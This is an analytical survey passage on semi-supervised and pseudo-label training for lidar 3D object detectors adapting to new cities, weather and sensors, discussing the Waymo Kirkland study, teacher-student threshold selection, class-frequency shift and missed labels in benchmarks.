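Visionary first trained its detector on six public driving datasets with different lidars. It then found the ground in each scan and transformed the points to level the ground and match a standard viewpoint. This step added 5.1 points of mAP and needs only the scan from the new platform. The runner-up, again Point Loom, relied on self-training and ran its detector on copies of each scan shifted up and down by 0.4 m for cars and 0.6 m for pedestrians. A third team, DUTLu, measured the gain from each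 of its two main steps. Randomly tilting the training scans raised AP for cars by 14.5 points, and self-training added another 11.0.

The weakness that Wang and colleagues found in 2020 remains. Visionary's score for cars drops from 64.2 to 25.4 when the required IoU rises from 0.5 to 0.7, and the best entry on this stricter test scored only 30.9. The challenge results do not include a detector trained on labelled quadruped recordings, so we can't tell from them how much of this loss is due to the move. Even such a detector might not give an upper limit, because in the original Pi3DET experiments a PV-RCNN trained on the small labelled quadruped set scored 40.2 at an IoU of 0.7, while one that Pi3DET-Net had adapted from nuScenes scored 46.4.

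## Learning from unlabelled driving in a new city: the Waymo Kirkland experiment

Self-driving companies can record far more driving in a new city than they can afford to label. *Pseudo-labeling for Scalable 3D Object Detection* (Caine, Roelofs and colleagues, 2021) tested how much a detector can learn from such unlabelled recordings. The researchers, from Google and Waymo, used labelled drives from San Francisco, Phoenix and Mountain View, and wanted to detect vehicles and pedestrians in Kirkland, a city near Seattle where almost all of the recordings were made in rainy weather. They left out cyclists because the data contained too few. Detectors and automatic labelling have improved a lot since 2021, but the study is still useful because it gives scores for both the old cities and the new one.

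### From 79 labelled drives to 1,358

The method has three steps:

1. Train a teacher on the labelled drives.
2. Run the teacher on the unlabelled drives and keep each box with a confidence above 0.5 as a pseudo-label.
3. Train a student on the labelled and pseudo-labelled drives together.

In the main experiment, the teacher learned from 79 drives of about 20 seconds each, which is 10% of the labelled training drives from the original cities. It then labelled the other 719 drives from those cities and 560 from Kirkland. Human labels existed for 80 of the Kirkland drives, but the researchers did not train on those labels. The student learned from all 1,358 drives, with human labels used for fewer than 6% of them.

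The student was an ordinary PointPillars, which is fast enough to run in a car. The teacher runs offline and can be slower, so the team used a PointPillars with four times as many channels in each layer and gave it four consecutive lidar frames at once. The confidence threshold of 0.5 worked well for most teachers. But the large pedestrian teachers' confidence scores were systematically too low, and lowering the threshold to 0.3 produced better students. The best threshold therefore depends on how well the teacher's confidence is calibrated.

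Caine and colleagues chose whole drives for the labelled 10%, rather than single frames. The lidar records ten frames a second, so if they had picked 10% of the frames at random, about two thirds of the unlabelled frames would have been within half a second of a labelled one. The teacher would already have been trained on most of the same cars with correct boxes, in nearly the same positions, and its pseudo-labels would have been unrealistically good. Companies usually label whole drives because following each object from frame to frame is efficient.

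### Higher scores in both places, and almost the same gap

The baseline in this table is a PointPillars model trained only on the 79 labelled drives. The gap is the score in the original cities minus the score in Kirkland.

| AP | Vehicles, baseline | Vehicles, student | Pedestrians, baseline | Pedestrians, student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original cities | 49.1 | 58.9 | 53.4 | 64.6 |
| Kirkland | 26.1 | 37.2 | 14.5 | 27.1 |
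| Gap | 23.0 | 21.7 | 38.9 | 37.5 |

Training on pseudo-labels raised all of the student's scores by about 10 to 13 points without any human labels from Kirkland. But the gap between the two places shrank by only 1.3 points for vehicles and 1.4 for pedestrians, so most of the improvement was common to both places.

Part of the gain came from the larger teacher. With a teacher the same size as the student, vehicle AP in Kirkland rose by 7.4 points instead of 11.1, and pedestrian AP by 4.6 instead of 12.6. The pedestrian student roughly matched its large teacher, which scored 64.0 in the original cities and 27.6 in Kirkland. The vehicle student did better than its large teacher, which scored 54.1 in the original cities and 30.4 in Kirkland.

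A student can outperform its teacher if the teacher's mistakes are partly random. If the teacher misses a wet car in one frame but finds it, or a similar car, in many others, the student trains on far more correct examples than omissions and may learn to find the car in every frame. This doesn't work for an object that the teacher misses every time.

### Absolute gain or remaining gap?

For a company deciding whether its cars can drive in Kirkland, the Kirkland score is more useful than the gap, because a detector that performs badly everywhere can still have a small gap. Relying on the gap also assumes that the score from the dry cities is attainable in the rain. Adding the 80 human-labelled Kirkland drives to all 798 from the original cities raised vehicle AP in Kirkland only from 41.8 to 45.0, while the detector trained without them scored 63.0 in the original cities. More local labels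 would probably have helped further, but a detector can't find a car if the lidar gets no points back from it.

The absolute gain isn't enough to show whether pseudo-labels make a detector less sensitive to a change of place, because any improvement to the detector tends to raise its scores in both the original cities and Kirkland. Ratios don't settle the question either, because the answer depends on which ratio is used. The vehicle student keeps 63% of its original-city score in Kirkland and the baseline only 53%, so the student looks more robust. But pseudo-labels removed 19% of the shortfall from a perfect score in the original cities and only 15% in Kirkland.

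A more informative comparison is between the student and an ordinary detector that performs equally well at home. A PointPillars trained on human labels for half of the original drives scored 57.7 on vehicles at home and 37.0 in Kirkland, almost the same as the student's 58.9 and 37.2. So for vehicles, the student in the main experiment was about as robust as a detector trained on five times as many human labels, but no more robust than expected from its home score.

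Other results in the study are more favourable. With 20% of the labels, the vehicle student scored 61.2 in the original cities and 44.2 in Kirkland, while a detector trained on all the human labels from the original cities scored 63.0 and 41.8. The pedestrian student from the main experiment also scored higher in Kirkland than the fully supervised detector (27.1 against 24.8), although it scored 4.4 points lower in the original cities.

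Caine and colleagues made this comparison across many models. Home and Kirkland scores lay close to a straight line for both teachers and students, but the students' line was slightly, and statistically significantly, steeper (p < 0.001). The researchers concluded that students are "slightly more robust" to the change, which is a fair description and a much weaker claim than the 11-point gain might suggest.

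### Better teachers, fewer labels and more drives

Better teachers generally produced better students. For example, the team trained teachers on all the labelled drives, with and without *data augmentation*, which here meant randomly rotating and mirroring the lidar scenes. The teacher without augmentation scored 56.3 on vehicles in the original cities, and its student, trained with augmentation, scored 62.2. The teacher with augmentation scored 63.0, and its student, also trained with augmentation, scored 64.2. When only the teacher had augmentation, the student scored 3.5 points below its teacher, at 59.5.

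Pseudo-labels helped most when human labels were scarce. In the original cities, the gain for vehicles over the baseline was 9.8 points with 10% of the labels and 7.7 with 20%. With all the labels, only the 560 Kirkland drives remained for the teacher to label, and the gain fell to 1.2 points. A wider teacher no longer produced a better student in that setting. The researchers suspected that the student had too little unlabelled data, so they obtained about 8,000 more drives from Kirkland and 67,000 from San Francisco.

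| AP in Kirkland | Vehicles | Pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| 798 labelled drives from the original cities | 41.8 | 24.8 |
| The same, plus 80 labelled Kirkland drives | 45.0 | 30.3 |
| The same 798, plus 560 unlabelled Kirkland drives | 44.5 | 28.4 |
| The same 798, plus about 8,000 unlabelled Kirkland drives | 48.0 | 29.3 |
| The same 798, plus about 8,000 from Kirkland and 67,000 from San Francisco, all unlabelled | 49.7 | 27.3 |

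Adding more unlabelled driving kept improving vehicle detection, and 8,000 unlabelled local drives helped more than 80 labelled ones. For pedestrians, the 80 labelled drives helped more, and adding San Francisco data lowered the score by 2 points. On the separate test set, the detector trained on the most data improved from 49.3 to 56.2 on vehicles in Kirkland but fell from 37.5 to 36.1 on pedestrians. The team suspected that the many scenes without pedestrians biased the training. A developer who added data until the vehicle score stopped rising could therefore make the car worse at detecting people.

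The study also reports three ideas that did not help much:

- **Soft labels.** Training the student to reproduce the teacher's confidence values, instead of treating each kept box as certain, made it slightly worse.
- **A second round.** Using the student as a new teacher added about 0.2 points in the original cities and 1.0 in Kirkland, which the team considered too little for the extra time.
- **Ignoring doubtful boxes.** The team tried excluding pseudo-labels in a middle range of confidence from training, so that they would count neither as objects nor as background. The best setting was to switch this off.

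Later methods often update the teacher continuously during training and select pseudo-labels more carefully than with a single threshold.

### Rain, place and the size of cars

Car size, which explained most of the gap between KITTI and Waymo, can't explain the gap here. The average vehicle box is 4.8 m long in the original cities and 4.6 m in Kirkland, and 2.1 m wide in both. A 4.8 m box centred on a 4.6 m car has an IoU of 0.96 if everything else is correct, far above the required 0.7.

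The design does not separate the effects of weather and place. About 99% of the frames from the original cities are dry and 98% of those from Kirkland are rainy, so moving a detector to Kirkland changes both the streets and the weather. Either change could lower its score, and the student could have improved by learning what wet cars look like or what Kirkland looks like.

Later in 2021, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *SPG*, looked for the cause by collecting the few dry frames from Kirkland. They trained a PointPillars on the original cities and tested it in three conditions:

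| | Vehicle AP | Missing lidar points per frame | Lidar points per vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original cities, almost all dry | 56.5 | 23,000 | 306 |
| Kirkland, dry | 56.0 | 25,100 | 304 |
| Kirkland, rainy | 34.7 | 42,800 | 222 |

These results suggest that rain caused nearly all of the loss for vehicles and the new location almost none. But only about 400 Kirkland frames are dry, about two drives' worth, and neighbouring frames show mostly the same cars. Two drives that happened to be easy could produce such a score. The lidar counts are more convincing because they also provide a mechanism. Wet surfaces return fewer pulses, so each car has 27% fewer points.

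The pattern of missing points seems to matter as well as their number. When Xu and colleagues randomly deleted 17% of the points during training, to match the average loss in Kirkland, vehicle AP there rose by only 0.8. Real rain removes points in irregular patches. Their method, SPG, learns to fill in such patches on likely objects, without training on Kirkland data. It raised vehicle AP in Kirkland from 34.7 to 41.6, but also from 57.3 to 62.4 in the original cities, so the gap shrank by less than 2 points, much as it did with pseudo-labels. A newer detector, PV-RCNN, made a bigger difference than either method, scoring 55.2 in Kirkland without any adaptation.

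For pedestrians, the location probably matters more, because Kirkland has so few of them. Caine and colleagues found an average of 0.57 pedestrians per scene in Kirkland's validation set, compared with 12.4 in the original cities. Suppose a detector finds 80% of pedestrians and reports one false pedestrian per scene. In the original cities it would make about 9.9 correct detections for each false one, a precision of 91%. In Kirkland it would make 0.46, a precision of 31%, even though its recall and its rate of false detections per scene are unchanged. This difference in how common pedestrians are is called prior probability shift, and it may account for a good part of the gap of almost 40 points. Having so few pedestrians also makes the score unreliable, so a change of 1 or 2 points in Kirkland may mean little.

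### Automatic labelling by larger models

In 2021 the teacher model was a larger version of the student. Labelling systems now often combine several detectors trained on different datasets, or use models trained on huge collections of images and text.

*Auto-Labelling-Based Domain Transfer for 3D Object Detection* (Finkbeiner, Buettner and colleagues, 2026) used the first approach to adapt detectors trained on data from cars to data recorded from a bicycle in Munich. Its labelling system runs detectors trained on Waymo, nuScenes and Lyft, merges their boxes and tracks the objects over time. It labelled 941 frames without manual correction. Training four nuScenes detectors further on these labels raised their mAP from 48.4–63.5 to 71.8–77.2. CenterPoint, the weakest of the four, improved from 27.9 to 59.7 on pedestrians.

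All four students did better than the automatic labels, which scored 63.9. Some of this advantage may come from the scoring, because the labels were selected cautiously and leave out many objects, while a detector can also output low-confidence boxes, and AP credits the correct ones. The test set is also small, with 86 frames from three 15-second recordings. Annotators made the test labels by correcting the automatic ones, so an object that the labelling system missed may be more likely to be missing from the test labels too.

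*Vision-language models*, which learn from images paired with text, can find objects from a written description, so they need no driving labels for a new class. In *Robust Object Detection with Pseudo Labels from VLMs Using Per-Object Co-Teaching*, Bhaskar, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025) used one such model, OWLv2, to draw 2D boxes on camera images. They trained a small, fast detector on these boxes, discarding suspicious ones, and compared it with the same detector trained on human labels. BDD100K is a large and varied set of driving images, and ACDC contains images of driving in bad weather and at night.

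| mAP for 2D boxes | Machine labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 46.6 | 90.3 |
| BDD100K | 43.2 | 51.9 |
| ACDC | 27.3 | 29.6 |

The difference on ACDC is probably small because the detector does badly there even with human labels. Bhaskar and colleagues instead take it as a sign that their method reaches its full potential in adverse conditions. OWLv2's boxes scored 18.8 on ACDC, compared with 32.3 on KITTI, so the labels were also worse in bad weather. As in Kirkland, a small remaining gap is hard to interpret without the score itself.

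Drawing 3D boxes is harder because cameras and lidar capture only part of each object. *AmodalBox* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) generates the missing part. One model finds objects in the camera images from a list of class names, and another outlines and tracks them. A third turns the clearest picture of each object into a complete 3D shape, which the software fits to the lidar points and encloses in a box. A detector trained on these labels scored 42.8 mAP on nuScenes, compared with 28.7 for the best earlier automatic method that the team trained in the same way. CenterPoint, trained on human labels, scored 59.3 on the clean nuScenes data in Dong and colleagues' benchmark.

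The boxes are still imprecise. On Waymo, a detector trained on them scored 82.9 AP for vehicles at an IoU of 0.5, but only 36.2 at the usual 0.7. For pedestrians, it scored 55.9 at an IoU of 0.3 and 6.4 at the usual 0.5. Most pedestrians in nuScenes have 15 lidar points or fewer, too few to fit a shape reliably. Lee and colleagues warn that bad weather can disrupt the matching between pictures and shapes, so the method may be least reliable in conditions like Kirkland's.

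A few human labels can greatly improve the results. When Bhaskar and colleagues replaced 10% of the machine labels on KITTI with human ones, mAP rose from 46.6 to 58.0, and with 25% it reached 77.8. In *Unified Unsupervised and Sparsely-Supervised 3D Object Detection*, He, Zhao and Chen (2026) combined machine labels with human labels for about 2% of KITTI's objects. Their detector scored 82.2 AP on cars of moderate difficulty, compared with 84.9 for a detector trained on all the human labels, and the two were practically equal on pedestrians and cyclists. On nuScenes, which has more classes and sparser lidar data, using 10% of the labels gave only 38.7 mAP, compared with 56.1 for full labelling, and the score for bicycles fell from 35.4 to zero.

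Large models can also help human annotators instead of replacing them. At the self-driving company Aurora, Chen, Khaitan and Djuric (2026), in *Improving 3D Labeling in Self-Driving by Inferring Vehicle Information*, used vision-language models to identify a car's make, model and generation from pictures and give its factory dimensions. An annotator then starts from a box of that size. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, identified 98% of the vehicles correctly. Seen from above, its boxes had an average IoU of 0.883 with the human labels. Boxes of a typical size for each vehicle type reached 0.850, even though that method took the correct type from the labels. In one case, the model's dimensions also revealed that the human label for a partly hidden Volvo was 0.62 m too short, because the lidar had reached only the car's rear half.

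On Waymo's data the average IoU was only 0.77, and part of the disagreement was about what a box should contain. Waymo's label for one Toyota Prius was 0.4 m wider than the car's factory width because it included the mirrors, and the label for a pickup truck was 0.92 m too tall, apparently because of an antenna. Such inclusions may partly explain why cars are wider in Waymo's data than in KITTI's. An automatic labeller therefore needs to account for the dataset's labelling rules as well as the car's size. *AutoExpert* (Ma, Hua and Kong, 2025) tested whether models can label lidar data using the written guidelines given to human annotators and a few example images. Its improvements raised mAP on a version of nuScenes from 12.1 to 25.4, which is still low.

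## Which machine-made labels are kept, and which objects are lost

In the Kirkland experiment, a single teacher labelled every drive before the student began to train. Most current semi-supervised detectors instead update the teacher throughout training, so its pseudo-labels can improve along with the student. This feedback can also reinforce mistakes. If the teacher's confidence score for a pedestrian falls below the threshold, that person gets no box, the student learns to treat them as background, and the next version of the teacher gives them an even lower score.

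### A teacher that follows its student

Kong and Kim (2025), in *Learning Adaptive Pseudo-Label Selection for Semi-Supervised 3D Object Detection*, describe the usual loop in four stages:

1. Train a detector on the labelled scans and copy it, to get a teacher and a student.
2. Run the teacher on unlabelled scans and filter its predictions.
3. Train the student on the human labels and the remaining pseudo-labels.
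4. Move the teacher's weights slightly towards the student's, and return to stage 2.

The last stage uses a moving average:

θ_teacher ← ρ × θ_teacher + (1 − ρ) × θ_student

Here θ is all the weights of a network, and ρ is slightly below 1. The method comes from image classification. *Mean teachers are better role models* (Tarvainen and Valpola, 2017) sets ρ to 0.99 early in training and to 0.999 later. The influence of a student's weights on the teacher halves after about 70 steps at 0.99 and after about 690 at 0.999. The poor early students therefore soon have little effect on the teacher, which later averages over many better ones.

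Averaging smooths out errors that vary from step to step. But if the student mistakes the same kind of signpost for a person at every step, the teacher inherits the mistake in full. The teacher also has an easier task, because its scan is only lightly altered, while the student's has stronger random rotations, stretching or mirroring. Even so, *3DIoUMatch* (Wang, Cong and colleagues, 2020), which presents an early semi-supervised method for lidar detection, reports that the teacher's advantage is usually marginal. The method filters the teacher's predictions because the student is more accurate on some scans.

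### How missed pedestrians become background

Suppose the unlabelled recordings contain 1,000 pedestrians, and the teacher finds them with a recall of 60% and a precision of 90%. It produces 600 correct labels and about 67 false ones, and the other 400 people become background. In a new domain that lowers recall to 30%, 700 people become background. If precision stays at 90%, a developer who checks only the pseudo-labels will not notice the change, because nine in ten are still correct. (Human annotators overlook people too, and a teacher trained on their labels can start out with the same gaps.)

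The effect on the student depends on how the missed people compare with those the teacher found. Some pedestrians, such as those half hidden by parked cars, may all look alike to the student. The teacher's confidence in them varies from frame to frame, and it labels a share r of them. The student is then trained on similar examples with contradictory labels, and the usual training loss is lowest when its confidence in them equals r.

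With a threshold of 0.5 and r = 0.6, the student gives every pedestrian in the group a confidence of 0.6, and the teacher labels all of them once it matches the student. With r = 0.3, the student's confidence is 0.3, and the teacher eventually labels none. The same loop could raise recall from 60% to 100% or reduce it from 30% to zero. Real pedestrians differ from one another, so the effect is less extreme, but it helps explain why a method can work well in its original domain and fail in a new one.

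*Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (Arazo, Ortego and colleagues, 2019) defines *confirmation bias* as overfitting to incorrect pseudo-labels that the network predicted. The network becomes more confident in its mistakes and harder to correct. In the paper's image classification experiments, blending pairs of images and their labels lowered the error rate from 11.4% to 7.2% when 4,000 images had human labels. With only 500 human labels, the error rate was still 32.1%. A training batch of 100 images then contained one human label on average, so the team set a minimum number of human-labeled images per batch.

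Human labels can raise the model's confidence on half-hidden pedestrians above the threshold. If half of the training examples of these pedestrians have correct human labels and the teacher labels 30% of the rest, the best-fitting confidence is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65. This works only if the group appears in the human-labelled data, so human labels from dry streets may not help much with pedestrians in heavy rain.

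Yang and Condurache (2026), in *Collaborative Learning for Semi-Supervised LiDAR Semantic Segmentation*, measured the bias directly in networks that assign a class to every lidar point. Using nuScenes with 1% of the labels, they tracked how confident the networks were in their wrong predictions. This confidence rose steadily when several networks simply trained on one another's predictions. It fell in their own system, CoLLiS, where three networks process the lidar data in different formats and each learns from the other two according to how reliable they seem. CoLLiS can't correct an error that all three networks share.

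### Ignoring doubtful boxes and using soft labels

A developer can also leave uncertain regions out of training, so that they count neither as objects nor as background. Suppose 500 of the 700 missed pedestrians have a box with a confidence between 0.1 and 0.5. If the student skips these 500, it trains on 300 labelled pedestrians and 200 who have no box and are still treated as background. The labelled share rises from 30% to 60%, which is enough to reverse the decline in the simple example.

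In indoor scenes, Wang and colleagues went further and did not use pseudo-labels to teach the student what is background. The student learned about classes and box shapes only within 0.3 m of a pseudo-label. When they also trained it to separate objects from background, mAP fell from 47.2 to 40.1 on one indoor dataset, but only from 39.0 to 38.2 on another. Their KITTI version does use pseudo-labels to train the detector's first stage to separate objects from background, so missed pedestrians can still do harm.

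Skipping uncertain places also deprives the student of examples of posts and bins that it should learn to reject. It may not protect the skipped objects either. *Label Matching Semi-Supervised Object Detection* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2022) found that background dominated the remaining training examples, so the detector still tended to classify the ignored objects as background. The paper's method, LabelMatch, did better with *soft labels*, which train the student to reproduce the teacher's class probabilities for an uncertain box.

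A soft label of 0.3 keeps the student's confidence in an object near 0.3 instead of pushing it to zero, but does not by itself raise that confidence above the threshold. Soft labels also have to include the boxes that a strict threshold would reject. In the Kirkland study, they applied only to boxes the teacher had kept, so they could not recover a missed pedestrian.

### Fixed thresholds and a learned one

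3DIoUMatch filters machine-made boxes with fixed thresholds. Its KITTI version keeps a box only if the classification score is at least 0.4 and the predicted IoU is at least 0.5 for a car or 0.25 for a pedestrian or cyclist. It checks the predicted IoU as well because a detector can give a car a high classification score and still misplace the box.

With human labels for 1% of KITTI's training scans, the PV-RCNN detector scored 28.4 AP on cyclists. Adding all the teacher model's predictions as labels raised this to 30.7. Filtering those predictions by classification score raised it to 35.3, and also filtering by predicted IoU raised it to 36.4. With both filters, the detector scored 76.0 on cars and 31.7 on pedestrians, only 2.5 and 3.0 points higher than with human labels alone.

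The best threshold may differ between teachers. For 2D detection, *Building Blocks for Robust and Effective Semi-Supervised Real-World Object Detection* (2025) reports that 0.4 worked best with labels for 15% of KITTI or 10% of BDD100K, while 0.7 was better with 25%. A teacher trained on more labels makes more reliable predictions, so a strict threshold rejects fewer good ones. Scores also vary with class and distance.

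Kong and Kim therefore train two small networks to choose the pseudo-labels. One of them estimates how well a predicted box overlaps the true one. Its inputs are the class probabilities, the teacher's confidence that the box contains an object, the same confidence for a slightly altered copy of the scan, and the overlap between the boxes predicted from the two copies. The other network sets a threshold based on the object's class and distance. The system keeps a box when

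Q(scores) > T(class, distance)

where Q is the estimated quality and T the threshold. Both networks learn from the labelled scans, where the software can calculate the true IoU. Training penalises the threshold network when it rejects a box with an IoU of at least 0.8 or accepts a worse one. The two networks continue to train alongside the detector, so the thresholds adapt as the teacher changes.

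Tests of the method used 1% and 2% of the labels on KITTI, and 1% on Waymo. On KITTI, 1% is only 37 scans, which probably contain at most a handful of cyclists. The scores below are for the Voxel-RCNN detector with 1% of the labels, and the Waymo scores are for the easier of its two difficulty levels.

| AP | Cars or vehicles | Pedestrians | Cyclists |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, human labels only | 74.0 | 19.0 | 37.0 |
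| KITTI, with learned selection | 81.4 | 52.2 | 61.5 |
| Waymo, human labels only | 49.0 | 41.2 | 5.8 |
| Waymo, with learned selection | 58.8 | 30.6 | 34.8 |

Adding the unlabelled data improves all three classes on KITTI. On Waymo, it raises AP by 29 points for cyclists but lowers it by more than 10 for pedestrians. Pedestrian AP that also credits heading falls further, from 32.8 to 16.5. That is only 54% of the ordinary AP, and random headings would give about 50%, so a planner could learn little from this detector about which way a pedestrian is facing.

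Kong and Kim trace the problem to overconfidence. Among predictions with an objectness score above 0.8, 12% of the cars, 19% of the cyclists and 57% of the pedestrians (671 of 1,180) were wrong. Many of the false pedestrians were poles and signs, which look much like people in a sparse point cloud. A stricter threshold on this score would not remove them reliably, because the teacher model gives them high scores.

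The loss is avoidable, since other methods have improved pedestrian detection on the same benchmark. HSSDA, an earlier method that finds its thresholds by clustering the teacher's scores, raised the same detector's pedestrian AP from 41.2 to 43.9. Its published code leaves out the more doubtful pseudo-labels for pedestrians. Kong and Kim used the same settings for every class. They also tested only one selection of labelled drives on Waymo, but three selections of scans on KITTI.

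The KITTI gains may also be somewhat overstated, because the labelled 1% are single scans picked at random, not whole drives as in the Kirkland study and the Waymo test.

The choice of settings can favour one class over another even when the average is stable. At an IoU of 0.8, a box for a pedestrian 0.6 m wide can be at most 7 cm off to one side, while a car's box can be off by much more lengthwise. When the researchers raised the required IoU from 0.75 to 0.80 on KITTI, pedestrian AP rose from 47.0 to 52.2 and cyclist AP fell from 67.4 to 61.5. The mean over the three classes stayed at about 65.

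### More unlabelled data, with different gains by class

*GeoTeacher* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) adds to existing methods and keeps their filters. For each pseudo-label, it compares the network's internal features at nine points on the box (the centre, the corners and the middles of the sides, seen from above). The student learns to reproduce the teacher's pattern of similarities between these features, and each pseudo-label counts in proportion to the teacher's confidence. The method also randomly removes lidar points from parts of objects to imitate partial occlusion, but less often for distant objects, which already have few points.

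They tested it on ONCE, using about 5,000 labelled scans and up to a million unlabelled ones. The table also includes 3DIoUMatch and PTPM, a method whose teacher splits each scan into patches and processes them at high resolution.

| AP on ONCE | Vehicles | Pedestrians | Cyclists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 71.2 | 26.4 | 58.0 |
| 3DIoUMatch, 100,000 unlabelled scans | 73.8 | 30.9 | 56.8 |
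| 3DIoUMatch, 1 million | 75.8 | 35.7 | 59.7 |
| PTPM, 100,000 | 76.3 | 44.3 | 61.7 |
| PTPM with GeoTeacher, 100,000 | 79.3 | 44.6 | 64.1 |
| PTPM with GeoTeacher, 1 million | 79.7 | 51.4 | 66.0 |

With 3DIoUMatch, 100,000 unlabelled scans made the detector slightly worse at finding cyclists, although mAP rose from 51.9 to 53.8. A million scans turned this loss into a gain of 1.7 points, far less than the 9.3-point gain for pedestrians. The better teacher in PTPM made a bigger difference than the extra data. PTPM's pedestrian score with 100,000 scans is well above 3DIoUMatch's with a million.

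GeoTeacher also lowers some scores, despite its average gains. When Li and colleagues added it to another method, ProficientTeacher, AP for pedestrians more than 50 m away fell by 3 to 4 points with every amount of unlabelled data, whereas adding it to PTPM raised AP by 4 to 6 points. A fast car needs to detect these pedestrians early, so the choice of base method matters more for them than the overall score suggests.

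### When the new city has fewer pedestrians

LabelMatch sets a separate threshold for each class, assuming that the class is as common in the unlabelled images as in the labelled ones. If 1,000 labelled images contain 200 cyclists, then 9,000 unlabelled images should contain 1,800, so LabelMatch sets the threshold at the 1,800th highest cyclist score. Of the boxes that pass, it treats the top 20% as reliable and uses soft labels for the rest. The separate thresholds prevent a rare class from disappearing just because the teacher gives it low scores.

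The assumption can fail badly in a new place. Waymo's original cities average 12.4 pedestrians per scene, while Kirkland averages 0.57. In Kirkland, the rule would accept 12.4 pedestrian boxes per scene, at least 95% of them false. Even the "reliable" fifth would contain 2.5 boxes per scene, more than four times the number of real pedestrians. If a detector were adapted from Kirkland to the original cities instead, the rule would leave many pedestrians unlabeled. A detector adapted from Detroit to Miami could lose most of the motorcycles this way.

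Chen and colleagues tested this weakness with 2D detectors trained on Cityscapes. In one experiment, the unlabelled images were the same pictures with simulated fog added, so the class frequencies were identical. Mean AP rose from 30.9 without adaptation to 52.4 with it. This is good evidence that the method can cope with a change in appearance, but the experiment could not test a change in class frequencies, which real fog might cause if fewer people cycle in it.

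They also adapted the detector to BDD100K, which has different class frequencies and an average of 13.9 objects per image instead of 18.5. They ran the method again with the true BDD100K frequencies to measure how much the wrong assumption hurt performance.

| AP on BDD100K | No adaptation | Cityscapes frequencies | True frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 50.0 | 54.6 | 55.4 |
| People on foot | 35.8 | 42.9 | 44.8 |
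| Riders | 33.3 | 37.4 | 44.5 |
| Bicycles | 27.6 | 29.8 | 41.5 |
| Motorcycles | 18.4 | 25.7 | 38.6 |

Using the wrong frequencies lowered the scores for cars by less than 1 point, but those for riders, bicycles and motorcycles by 7 to 13. Bicycles gained only 2.2 points from adaptation instead of 13.9. A developer would not normally know the true frequencies, but could estimate them by labelling a small random sample from the new city. However, if a class appears in one image out of 500, a sample of 1,000 images would contain only about two examples of it.

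Software can also estimate class frequencies without new labels. *Improving realistic semi-supervised learning with doubly robust estimation* (2025), a study of classification, starts from *expectation maximisation*, which alternates between estimating the class of each unlabelled example and updating the model, including its estimate of how common each class is. This procedure suits prior probability shift, in which members of a class look the same everywhere. If rain makes pedestrians harder to recognise, such a method may underestimate how common they are.

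The LabelMatch experiments from 2022 used only camera images. The Pi3DET experiments from 2025 offer partial evidence for lidar. In them, self-training helped a nuScenes detector much more with KITTI's cars than with its cyclists. This gap is consistent with a class-frequency problem, but differences in labelling rules could also explain it.

Yang and Condurache tested their networks on Robo3D's simulated weather and sensor faults. Compared with ordinary training, their method lowered the corruption error for two networks (from 111.8 to 110.1 and from 115.1 to 111.5) and raised it for the third (from 98.6 to 99.8). The simulated weather and faults appeared only in the test, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a teacher network labels scans recorded in fog.

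### Too few labels or too few lidar points

A detector may do badly on a class because it has seen few labelled examples, or because the sensor records too little of each object. More labels can solve the first problem, while the second may need a better sensor. Both problems often affect rare road users, so a low score alone is not enough to tell them apart.

Wang and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that scarce labels lower detection scores. When they increased the share of KITTI's labels used from 1% to 100%, PV-RCNN's score rose by 9.5 points for cars (73.5 to 83.0), 29.2 for pedestrians (28.7 to 57.9) and 44.7 for cyclists (28.4 to 73.1). Only the number of labels changed, not the lidar or the objects, so the low cyclist score at 1% was mainly due to scarce labels.

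Even with all the labels, pedestrians scored 15 points below cyclists. Pedestrians are the more common class in KITTI, so scarcity can't easily explain the gap. More likely causes are their small size, their resemblance to poles, and the IoU test, which allows less error on a small box.

Results by distance give evidence about sensor data, because the lidar returns fewer points from objects that are farther away. These are pedestrian scores on ONCE, with PTPM and GeoTeacher in the last two rows:

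| Pedestrian AP | Under 30 m | 30–50 m | Over 50 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 29.3 | 24.1 | 18.1 |
| 100,000 unlabelled scans | 50.6 | 38.9 | 27.0 |
| 1 million unlabelled scans | 61.2 | 42.7 | 25.1 |

Going from 100,000 to a million unlabelled scans added 10.6 points at close range and nothing beyond 50 m. This suggests that sparse lidar data limits detection at long range. But the teacher may also reject most distant pedestrians, leaving the student without labels for them however many scans it receives. Adding human labels for distant pedestrians would help distinguish these explanations. If the long-range score still did not improve, the sensor would be the more likely cause.

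The results for bicycles are harder to interpret. CoLLiS still fails on them in nuScenes, where they make up 0.01% of the annotations. Yang and Condurache blame scarce data, but pasting extra examples of rare classes into the training scans helped only modestly. Because the task is to label individual points, the 0.01% may reflect both a shortage of bicycles and the few points that each thin bicycle contributes. The camera detector MonoDIS did far better on nuScenes bicycles than the lidar detector PointPillars, which also suggests that lidar captures too little of them, but MonoDIS's extra training examples may explain part of its lead.

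These experiments provide no separate results for children or strollers. The tests on KITTI, Waymo and ONCE put everyone on foot into one pedestrian class. nuScenes has separate labels for children and strollers, but its detection score counts children as pedestrians and leaves strollers out. If 1% of the labelled pedestrians are children, a detector that misses every child can still find 99% of pedestrians.

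Selecting pseudo-labels by class would not necessarily protect children either, because they share a threshold with adults. At 40 m, a 64-beam lidar with rows 0.31 m apart places five or six rows of points on an adult 1.75 m tall, but only three or four on a child 1.1 m tall. If the teacher therefore gives children lower confidence scores, the shared threshold will remove their labels more often than those of adults, and the student will train on even fewer examples of children.

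Comparing children and adults with similar numbers of lidar points would help separate the two causes. If the detector finds both equally often, the lack of points probably explains most of the difference. If it still misses more children, scarce examples or unfamiliar body proportions are more likely causes.

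## Objects missing from the labels: the re-annotation of KITTI

Semi-supervised methods treat human labels as correct in both training and scoring, but human annotators also miss objects. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026) measures how many by relabelling images from KITTI, Cityscapes and two datasets of everyday photographs, COCO and Pascal VOC. The new labels are 2D boxes, rectangles on a camera image, so they don't give an object's distance or its size in metres.

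### Points, boxes and votes

The relabelling had four stages:

1. Three people in turn looked at each image for one class at a time, such as cars, and marked a point on every car that did not have one yet. Their instructions were to mark doubtful objects too.
2. Two people in turn drew or corrected a tight box around each marked object.
3. At least 11 people judged each box separately, choosing a class or "can't solve".
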